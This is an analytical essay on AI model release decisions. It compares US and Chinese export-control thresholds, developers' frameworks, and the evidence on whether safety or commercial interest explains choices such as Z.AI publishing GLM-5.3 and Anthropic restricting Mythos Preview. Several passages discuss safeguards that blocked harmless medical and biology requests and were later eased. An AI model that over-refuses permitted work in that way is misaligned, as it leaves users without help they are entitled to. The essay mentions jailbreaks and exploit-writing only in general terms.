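Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters but uses 40 billion of them for each token. The company trained that base on 28.5 trillion tokens. The standard formula for training computation gives 6 × 4 × 10^10 × 2.85 × 10^13, or about 6.8 × 10^24 operations, which is 7% of the American threshold of 10^26. This leaves out the later training that improved GLM-5.3 over GLM-5.2. That training would have had to use almost 14 times as much computation as the original run to bring the total to the threshold.

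Multiplying by all 744 billion parameters gives 1.27 × 10^26 operations, which would wrongly place GLM-5.3 under entry 4E091. The entry counts only operations performed, and idle parameters perform none. Training on private data from a larger unpublished model could also have raised the total, because 4E091 sometimes adds the operations used to train the other model. Otherwise, GLM-5.3 was well below the entry's threshold and also outside American jurisdiction, because the Bureau of Industry and Security claimed authority over foreign models only above that same threshold.

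Publishing GLM-5.3 could still have loosened American controls on other models, through the entry's exclusion for weaker closed models. Suppose GLM-5.3 was the best published model, and its Chinese developer had found a way to train with fewer operations. If officials estimated that matching it by older methods would take 2 × 10^26 operations, the entry would no longer have covered any closed American model trained with less than that.

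It is less certain whether the Chinese draft would cover GLM-5.3. The model does not meet the compute test, and its 744 billion parameters fall well short of the two trillion in the parameter test. It could still meet the ranking test, which a note to the draft, translated in Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), defines as a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5, on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects. GLM-5.2 ranked fifth.

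If officials accepted FrontierSWE as a mainstream evaluation, both Z.AI models would count as restricted. KrASIA cautions that the result does not mean GLM-5.3 is as strong as Fable 5 in general, so a broader ranking might place it lower. The draft also restricts technology that uses AI to help find software flaws, and officials could argue that this covers a model with GLM-5.3's skills, whatever its rank.

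If export law restricted GLM-5.3, foreigners could still have used it through Z.AI's API. The company would have needed a licence to give the weights to a security firm abroad for testing, but only an automatic licence to publish them for everyone, and after publication the export controls would no longer have applied. Z.AI delayed because of doubts about whether its tests and controls were good enough for a model this skilled at hacking, but no official would have had to decide whether they were.

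Chinese developers have already begun to use the draft's interim procedure. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, cites a 22 October announcement by an account linked to state media that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration. The registration covered the open release of models and their licensing overseas, and was completed less than a week after the draft was published.

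### Models that only one side would restrict

Developers restrict several things that export law does not. OpenAI lets only eligible customers clone a voice, blocks most exploit writing in the public version of Astra, and vets laboratories for access to GPT-Rosalind. These are all hosted services, which neither 4E091 nor the Chinese draft covers. During the 11-day delay, Z.AI withheld weights that 4E091 would not have covered even if Z.AI had been an American company.

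Export law also covers models that a developer might consider safe. Under 4E091, an American company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have needed a licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil, even if the model fell below every threshold in the company's own framework. In China, a model's size alone can be enough to require a licence. China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max above two trillion parameters. The controls would not apply to Kimi K3, because Moonshot has already published it, but a new model of that size would need a licence even if it had no criminal use.

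These mismatches arise because developers' criteria and export controls have different purposes. Developers consider what any user could do with a model, while export controls concern who abroad obtains the technology and what it adds to a foreign country's abilities. An American criminal who wants to attack an American hospital is a serious problem for OpenAI's safeguards, but the case involves no export. A Canadian company that wants to run a model on its own servers may be harmless, but export licences exist to check recipients of this kind.

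Much of the Chinese draft has little to do with misuse of models. It restricts AI chip designs at 14 nanometres or below and the technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips, according to Token Runner. These would help a foreign competitor far more than a criminal. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) notes that the controls generally don't apply to products made with the listed technologies. China would keep the know-how at home while still selling the products, and the exemption for hosted models follows the same principle.

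The draft's biology entries come closer to a developer's concerns. Yicai Global reports that the draft would ban the export of methods for genetically modifying disease-causing microbes and for strengthening their traits by growing them through repeated generations. But these are laboratory methods, and a design model like Evo 2 would probably be covered by neither the biomedical entries nor the tests for large models.

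The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mixed the two purposes. Officials were worried about a jailbreak, which works equally well for Americans and foreigners, but they used a law that restricts access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' citizenship, it could have obeyed the order and still left the jailbreak available to every American customer. The order removed that risk only because Anthropic could not check citizenship and so switched the models off for everyone.

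Developers and governments agree on some points. Both treat private weights as more sensitive than hosted use, and both make allowances for what is already public. Meta's framework uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the two export rules, but only to choose which models to examine. Meta then tests what those models can do before deciding whether to release them, a step that neither export rule has.

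### Proposals for common thresholds and outside decisions

METR found halting conditions at eight developers. This reflects agreement about what a framework should contain, but not about where to set its thresholds or what to do when a model crosses one.

Work on a shared measure is most advanced for jailbreaks. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with other companies after the June order, and OpenAI said in September that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system. Z.AI could not use such a scale to decide whether to publish a model's weights, because a person who has the weights may not need a jailbreak.

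Developers only partly share thresholds for dangerous abilities. The US government's classified tests apply one standard to every developer, but they cover only hacking and are used only to choose which models go to voluntary review. DeepSeek took its red lines from an outside framework instead of writing its own. If other Chinese developers adopted the same framework, outsiders could at least compare their decisions against a single text.

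Common thresholds would also require common test conditions. On ExploitGym, a test of writing exploits, Z.AI adjusted the time limit for each model's speed in producing text, as noze points out. This is a fair way to compare skill, but the number of hours an attack takes may matter more to a defender. Two developers with different time limits could honestly report results that put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold.

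One argument against a single standard is that if every company used the same test, they would all miss any new kind of attack the test failed to detect. Different frameworks give some protection against that, and Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview shows that a company can act on a danger its written thresholds omit. This argument is reasonable for hosted models, because each company can correct its own mistake. It is much weaker for published weights, because the most permissive developer determines what everyone can download, however cautious the others are.

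Some of the debate is about who should decide whether a model is released. *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a TIME article that raised this question in April about GPT-Rosalind and Mythos. Neither the June executive order nor the September White House accord gives anyone outside the developer the power to stop a release.

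A narrower arrangement would leave hosted releases to the companies and require outside approval only for publishing the weights of a model above a shared threshold. DeepSeek already separates the two decisions, although it makes both itself. The outside body would have fewer cases to judge and could concentrate on irreversible decisions. In the United States, the requirement would face a free-speech challenge. It would also do little good if the leading open-weight developers were in a country that did not adopt it.

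## Whether commercial interest explains the decisions better

Developers' published criteria leave much of their behaviour unexplained, and commercial interest is the obvious alternative explanation. A company can keep charging for access to a model it hosts, but it can't charge for the weights for long once anyone may copy them. Warning that a model is dangerous is therefore convenient for a company that already wants to keep the weights private.

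### What each explanation predicts

Developers who base release decisions on danger would restrict models after alarming test results, and would ease restrictions when safeguards improve or equally capable models are already in circulation. Developers motivated by profit would instead keep the models that sell closed and publish the ones that lag behind, regardless of the test results.

Safety concerns and commercial interest are hard to separate as explanations because the same abilities make a model both dangerous and valuable. Hacking skill grows with coding skill, which customers pay for, so a company concerned about safety would often make the same decision as one seeking profit. Cases where the two motives conflict are more useful for telling which one explains a decision.

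| Case | If danger decides | If profit decides | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak model from a company that sells access | Publish the weights | Keep the weights | Anthropic keeps the weights of every Claude model |
| A dangerous model that would sell well | Limit access until safeguards work | Sell it at once | Anthropic kept Mythos-class models off general sale for 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview |
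| A model that lags its rivals but tests as dangerous | Keep the weights | Publish the weights | Meta kept Muse Spark's weights in April 2026, then in August planned to publish those of a later version |
| A model with strong hacking skills from a company that wins users with open weights | Keep the weights, or wait until defenders are ready | Publish quickly | Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights after 11 days |

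Neither explanation fits all four cases.

### Private weights and restricted access are separate decisions

Keeping a model's weights private and limiting who may use a hosted model are separate decisions, though people who argue about motives often treat them as one. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their most advanced models private. Anthropic also does this with its small, cheap models. Profit can explain withholding the weights of any model still on sale, but danger cannot explain withholding those of the small models, because publishing a model weaker than those already available for download would add almost no risk.

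Retired models no longer earn anything and are no longer dangerous by current standards, so neither current revenue nor danger explains why companies withhold the weights. The most likely reason is that the weights would show rivals how the company designs its models. A company that sells access to its models can still publish old ones, as xAI did in August 2025 with the weights of Grok 2.5.

Limiting hosted access is much rarer, and it turns paying customers away. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI did the same with voice cloning, GPT-Rosalind and Astra's advanced hacking functions. A critic who thinks profit drove these decisions has to explain how the company gained by refusing customers. Sometimes the gain is clear, as when Google DeepMind's limits on AlphaFold 3 protected its sister company's drug business. But a company's general preference for private weights does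 not explain limits on hosted access, so the critic has to show the gain in each case.

### Who gains from publishing weights

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) studied which developers publish their language models, using data on major releases and their scores on a widely used benchmark. The further a model was ahead of the best open one, the less likely its developer was to publish it. A lead ten points larger, on a 100-point scale, lowered the chance of publication by 10 to 11 percentage points.

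Withholding the models that are furthest ahead of the best open model doesn't prove a commercial motive, because a developer that cared only about safety would do the same. A bigger lead is worth more money, but it is also a rough measure of the marginal risk of publishing the model.

Habibi also found that, other things being equal, the largest technology companies were 20% more likely than other for-profit developers to publish a model. A model is equally dangerous whoever publishes it, so this gap probably comes from differences in their businesses.

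Habibi explains it with a mathematical model of a company that wants to maximise profit. The company can sell access and earn money now, or publish the weights and let outsiders improve the model, which it then builds into its own products. The choice depends on how many such products it has:

- A small company with few products gains little from outsiders' improvements, so it sells access.
- A company with a substantial share of the products that could use the model gains most from publishing it.
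- A company that owned nearly all those products could make the improvements with its own staff, so it would have less reason to publish.

Habibi argues that language models have so many uses that even the largest companies are in the middle group. The benefits also reach people outside the company. After Meta released LLaMA in 2023, language model researchers became measurably more active.

The model also predicts that a company far ahead of the open models may want to slow them down. Habibi connects this to large companies' calls for regulation of open releases. Such a call may be sincere, but it deserves more scrutiny when it comes from a company that sells access to a leading model.

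The study dates from January 2025, before any developer had a model like Mythos Preview. Most of the decisions it covers were about models that posed little risk of catastrophe, so it is good evidence that companies often keep weights private for ordinary business reasons. It is much weaker evidence of what they do when tests indicate that a model is highly dangerous.

### How markets react to open releases

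*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compares yields on long-term US government bonds in the 15 trading days before and after each of 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open and 24 closed. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open release. For all releases together, the change was close to zero.

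Björkegren found that investors' reactions did not differ meaningfully with the model's performance or its distance from the frontier. Among open releases, they also did not differ meaningfully by whether the developer was Chinese. Investors may therefore have reacted to openness itself. They might expect the gains to go to different people, or expect more companies to borrow money to build their own systems.

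The evidence is fragile. It depends on developers not having chosen release dates for reasons connected with the bond market, and in some of Björkegren's checks the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the existing trend. Bond yields also reflect the whole economy, so they are weak evidence about any one developer's profits. Share prices would be more relevant, and Björkegren saw hints that shares in American technology companies closely tied to AI did worse around open releases, particularly in 2023 and 2024, but the figures were too noisy for a firm conclusion.

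Two studies found that open models cost 70% to 90% less to use than closed models of equal ability. At that rate, a closed model priced at $10 per million tokens competes with an open one at $1 to $3. A leading developer that published its weights would give up most of what it can charge.

### Meta's two changes of direction

Habibi quotes Mark Zuckerberg saying in 2023 that he did not expect LLaMA to bring in much revenue soon. Meta wanted to build the technology into its own products, so it fitted Habibi's middle group well. By April 2026 Meta had spent heavily on its new Superintelligence Labs and might well have wanted to sell access. But Muse Spark was behind its rivals, and the simple commercial prediction is that Meta would have published it. Meta's finding that the model had probably reached High for chemistry and biology explains the decision not to publish at least as well as commercial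 interest does.

When Meta returned to open weights in August, Zuckerberg argued in an essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that the United States needed open models to compete with China's. Nolan suggests that Meta was also trying to reassure investors and regain momentum after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

The plan for Muse Spark 1.2 fits the commercial explanation much better than the April decision does. A month earlier, Meta had rated the previous version High before safeguards, and Nolan does not list reduced danger among the reasons for the new plan. The test is whether Meta reduces the risk before publishing, as its framework requires, and shows the results.

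Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, is less informative because small models are usually both less dangerous and harder to sell at a high price.

### Why Chinese developers publish

Kendra Schaefer, a technology-policy analyst, said on the Trivium China Podcast that companies around the world want cheap AI they can control, and that few competitive American models offer it. Chinese developers have far less money than their American rivals but face little competition in this part of the market. She expects their advantage to last longest in poorer countries, where start-ups and public institutions have small budgets. She thinks a permanent ban on exporting open models would give up the most momentum Chinese technology has ever had abroad.

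Customers who want control partly want freedom from the developer's safeguards. In July, Hugging Face used a Chinese model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, after American models refused to help. So for Z.AI, the feature that makes open weights hazardous is also a reason to choose them. Commercial interest explains why Z.AI delayed publishing GLM-5.3 only briefly, but a company motivated by commercial interest alone would not have delayed at all.

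Chinese developers do keep some models closed. Alibaba published the weights of many of its Qwen3 models in 2025 but offered the largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a hosted service. A company might do this to attract users with free models and sell them the best one, or because it thought its most capable model was the riskiest, so the pattern alone doesn't show which motive applied. DeepSeek's short-lived policy would have made the motive easier to judge, because it required the company to state in each model's documentation why it had decided to publish the model.

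Beijing's priorities may soon matter more than the developers'. Schaefer says officials are weighing competitiveness against security and against keeping control of Chinese technology. Before China issued its October draft, she guessed that officials would let companies offer a new model online immediately but make them wait for approval to release the weights. The draft's automatic licences are considerably milder than the approval requirement she predicted.

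### Prices, computing capacity and copying

Anthropic's pricing doesn't fit the idea that it restricted the Project Glasswing model to charge more. Scarcity can support a high price, and Anthropic did charge partners five times its price for Claude Opus 4.6, but it more than halved the partners' price in June. It had also promised the original partners up to $100 million in credits, an average of up to $2 million each for about 50 organisations, so they could do a lot of work before they paid anything.

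The high price may instead mean that the model was expensive to run and that Anthropic lacked the chips to serve everyone. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) quotes the company's president, Daniela Amodei, calling training and serving models "a really big upfront cost". But a company that was only short of chips could have sold to the highest bidders, without limiting customers to defensive security work or giving free credits to people who maintain open-source software.

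Capacity could still have influenced the timing. If Anthropic could not have served many customers in April anyway, it lost fewer sales by restricting the model than it appears to have.

Developers may also limit access to a model because they fear distillation, in which rivals train their own models on its answers. Meta used the same technique to make Muse Glimmer from its own Muse Spark. A developer that limits access to its best model gives rivals fewer answers to train on, which protects its lead.

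A company that wanted to stop rivals from copying its model would exclude competitors and watch for bulk use. Anthropic has refused to serve companies controlled from China, though it may have done so for national security as well as profit. Concern about copying does not explain why Fable 5 blocks an ordinary customer's request for an exploit but answers questions about chemistry homework or tax law, since a rival could learn plenty from the permitted answers. Once Fable 5 was on general sale, the remaining restrictions matched the danger of a request much more closely than its value to a copier.

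### The charge that Mythos was publicity

Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too risky for general release while the company was reportedly preparing to go public. Fortune (2026), which put the company's value at about $380 billion in April, called the decision unusual but said it could pay off in the long run. By early June, investors had put in another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, Buntz reports. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public by then, and Fable 5 went on sale just over a week after the filing, according to Fortune (2026).

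techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, adds two details. Three days after the filing, Anthropic published a report proposing that the world keep the option of slowing AI development, but it would pause only if its competitors verifiably did too. That promise costs nothing unless everyone else agrees. The post also says that an unauthorised group got into Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, through a contractor's access to an outside supplier's systems. If so, the restriction was weaker than the announcement implied, although a leak is evidence of poor security rather than of bad faith.

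The dates make a commercial motive plausible, but they can't prove it. Anthropic's revenue was growing very quickly, which may explain most of the rise in its value. Any major decision in those months would also have fallen near some step towards the share sale.

Anthropic's defenders can point to evidence that OpenAI did not have for GPT-2. The Decoder describes several flaws that the model found in software that experts had examined for years:

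- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg sat in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times without noticing anything wrong.
- A 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system came with a working exploit that the model had built by itself.

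Outsiders can examine named flaws like these, while nobody could check OpenAI's 2019 warnings about mass-produced false news until someone tried to produce it. The flaws support Simon Willison's view that the warning about Mythos Preview was justified as well as good for publicity. A wish for attention might explain how loudly Anthropic announced the danger, but not why it then refused to sell the model.

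### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), made public on 26 October, states on its cover that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses a majority of the board, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters put to ordinary shareholders. This structure allows Anthropic's managers to give up profit for safety but does not specify when they should.

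Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 filing that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mowshowitz (2026), who reads the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, nevertheless thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. By his account, Anthropic told investors that slowing down has to happen across the industry and that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to build better AI.

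The most specific passage on restrictions is about the problems caused by Anthropic's safeguard of keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. Mowshowitz counts these problems among the reasons for a weak third quarter, along with unpopular versions of Opus and competition from Astra. The quarter was weak only in relative terms, since revenue rose 45% in three months to $16.8 billion.

Companies have a legal reason to disclose problems in a prospectus, because investors can sue over omissions. Lawyers also tend to list remote risks, so a mention proves little about the size of a problem. But this problem was already affecting customers, and Anthropic responded on 23 November by softening its data retention policy so that business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*).

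### What caution cost

Dario Amodei gave the fullest reply to the commercial explanation in a post on 21 October, which listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the post. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but held them back from general release until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. He added that rivals sometimes cite Anthropic's strict biology safeguards to win customers from it.

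Part of those four months would have passed anyway, since testing and preparing any model takes time. The 63 days after the April announcement are a fairer measure of the restriction. Mowshowitz's figures imply revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or roughly $8 billion over 63 days. If selling the model generally would have raised revenue by just 5%, waiting cost about $400 million. The 5% is an assumption, and a shortage of chips would lower the estimate, but the cost was probably much larger than the value of the credits Anthropic gave away.

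Anthropic later made its safeguards less disruptive for customers. In early September, while preparing its prospectus, it released new versions that it said would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions. Some users would see about 60% fewer interventions related to hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Customers' complaints clearly influenced Anthropic. Whether it gave up any safety depends on which requests the new safeguards let through. If the new classifiers stopped blocking harmless requests and caught as many dangerous ones as before, Anthropic eased the restriction because its safeguards had improved, as the capability explanation predicts. If the classifiers also caught fewer dangerous requests, Anthropic gave up some safety to increase sales.

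The pause that Amodei announced on 30 November seems at first to show that caution costs a developer little money. He said Anthropic had delayed training of its next model by at least six weeks, a delay he called "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees out of the teams that build its models. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

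A single morning's trading is weak evidence about the cost of a delay. Rumours had circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and these may have moved the price too. Investors may have expected the delay to be short. If investors do reward caution, the commercial explanation is harder to test, because a company that wanted only profit would have a reason to be careful.

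Amodei accepts part of the critics' case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and that Anthropic had "tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit". He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model may help build its successor, but Anthropic will try only 14 days on its own.

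### Evidence that could separate the motives

Developers already hold most of the evidence that would settle these disputes. Anthropic could publish how many dangerous requests its September safeguards missed and how many the previous versions missed. It could also disclose how much spare computing capacity it had in April and May. If it had plenty and still refused customers, a shortage of chips cannot explain the restriction.

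Records made before a decision would be better evidence than explanations given afterwards. A developer could publish a hash of its release criteria, as Anthropic published hashes of its write-ups of unpatched flaws. It would write down which test results would make it withhold a model, publish the hash before testing and reveal the text after the decision. Outsiders could then check whether the company had followed its criteria or changed them after seeing the model's commercial value.

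How a developer acts when safety costs it money is also evidence of its motives. Anthropic has said it may extend its pause if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January 2027. Ending the pause on schedule would fit either explanation. Extending it while a competitor sold a better model would be strong evidence that concern about danger had outweighed revenue, at least in that case.
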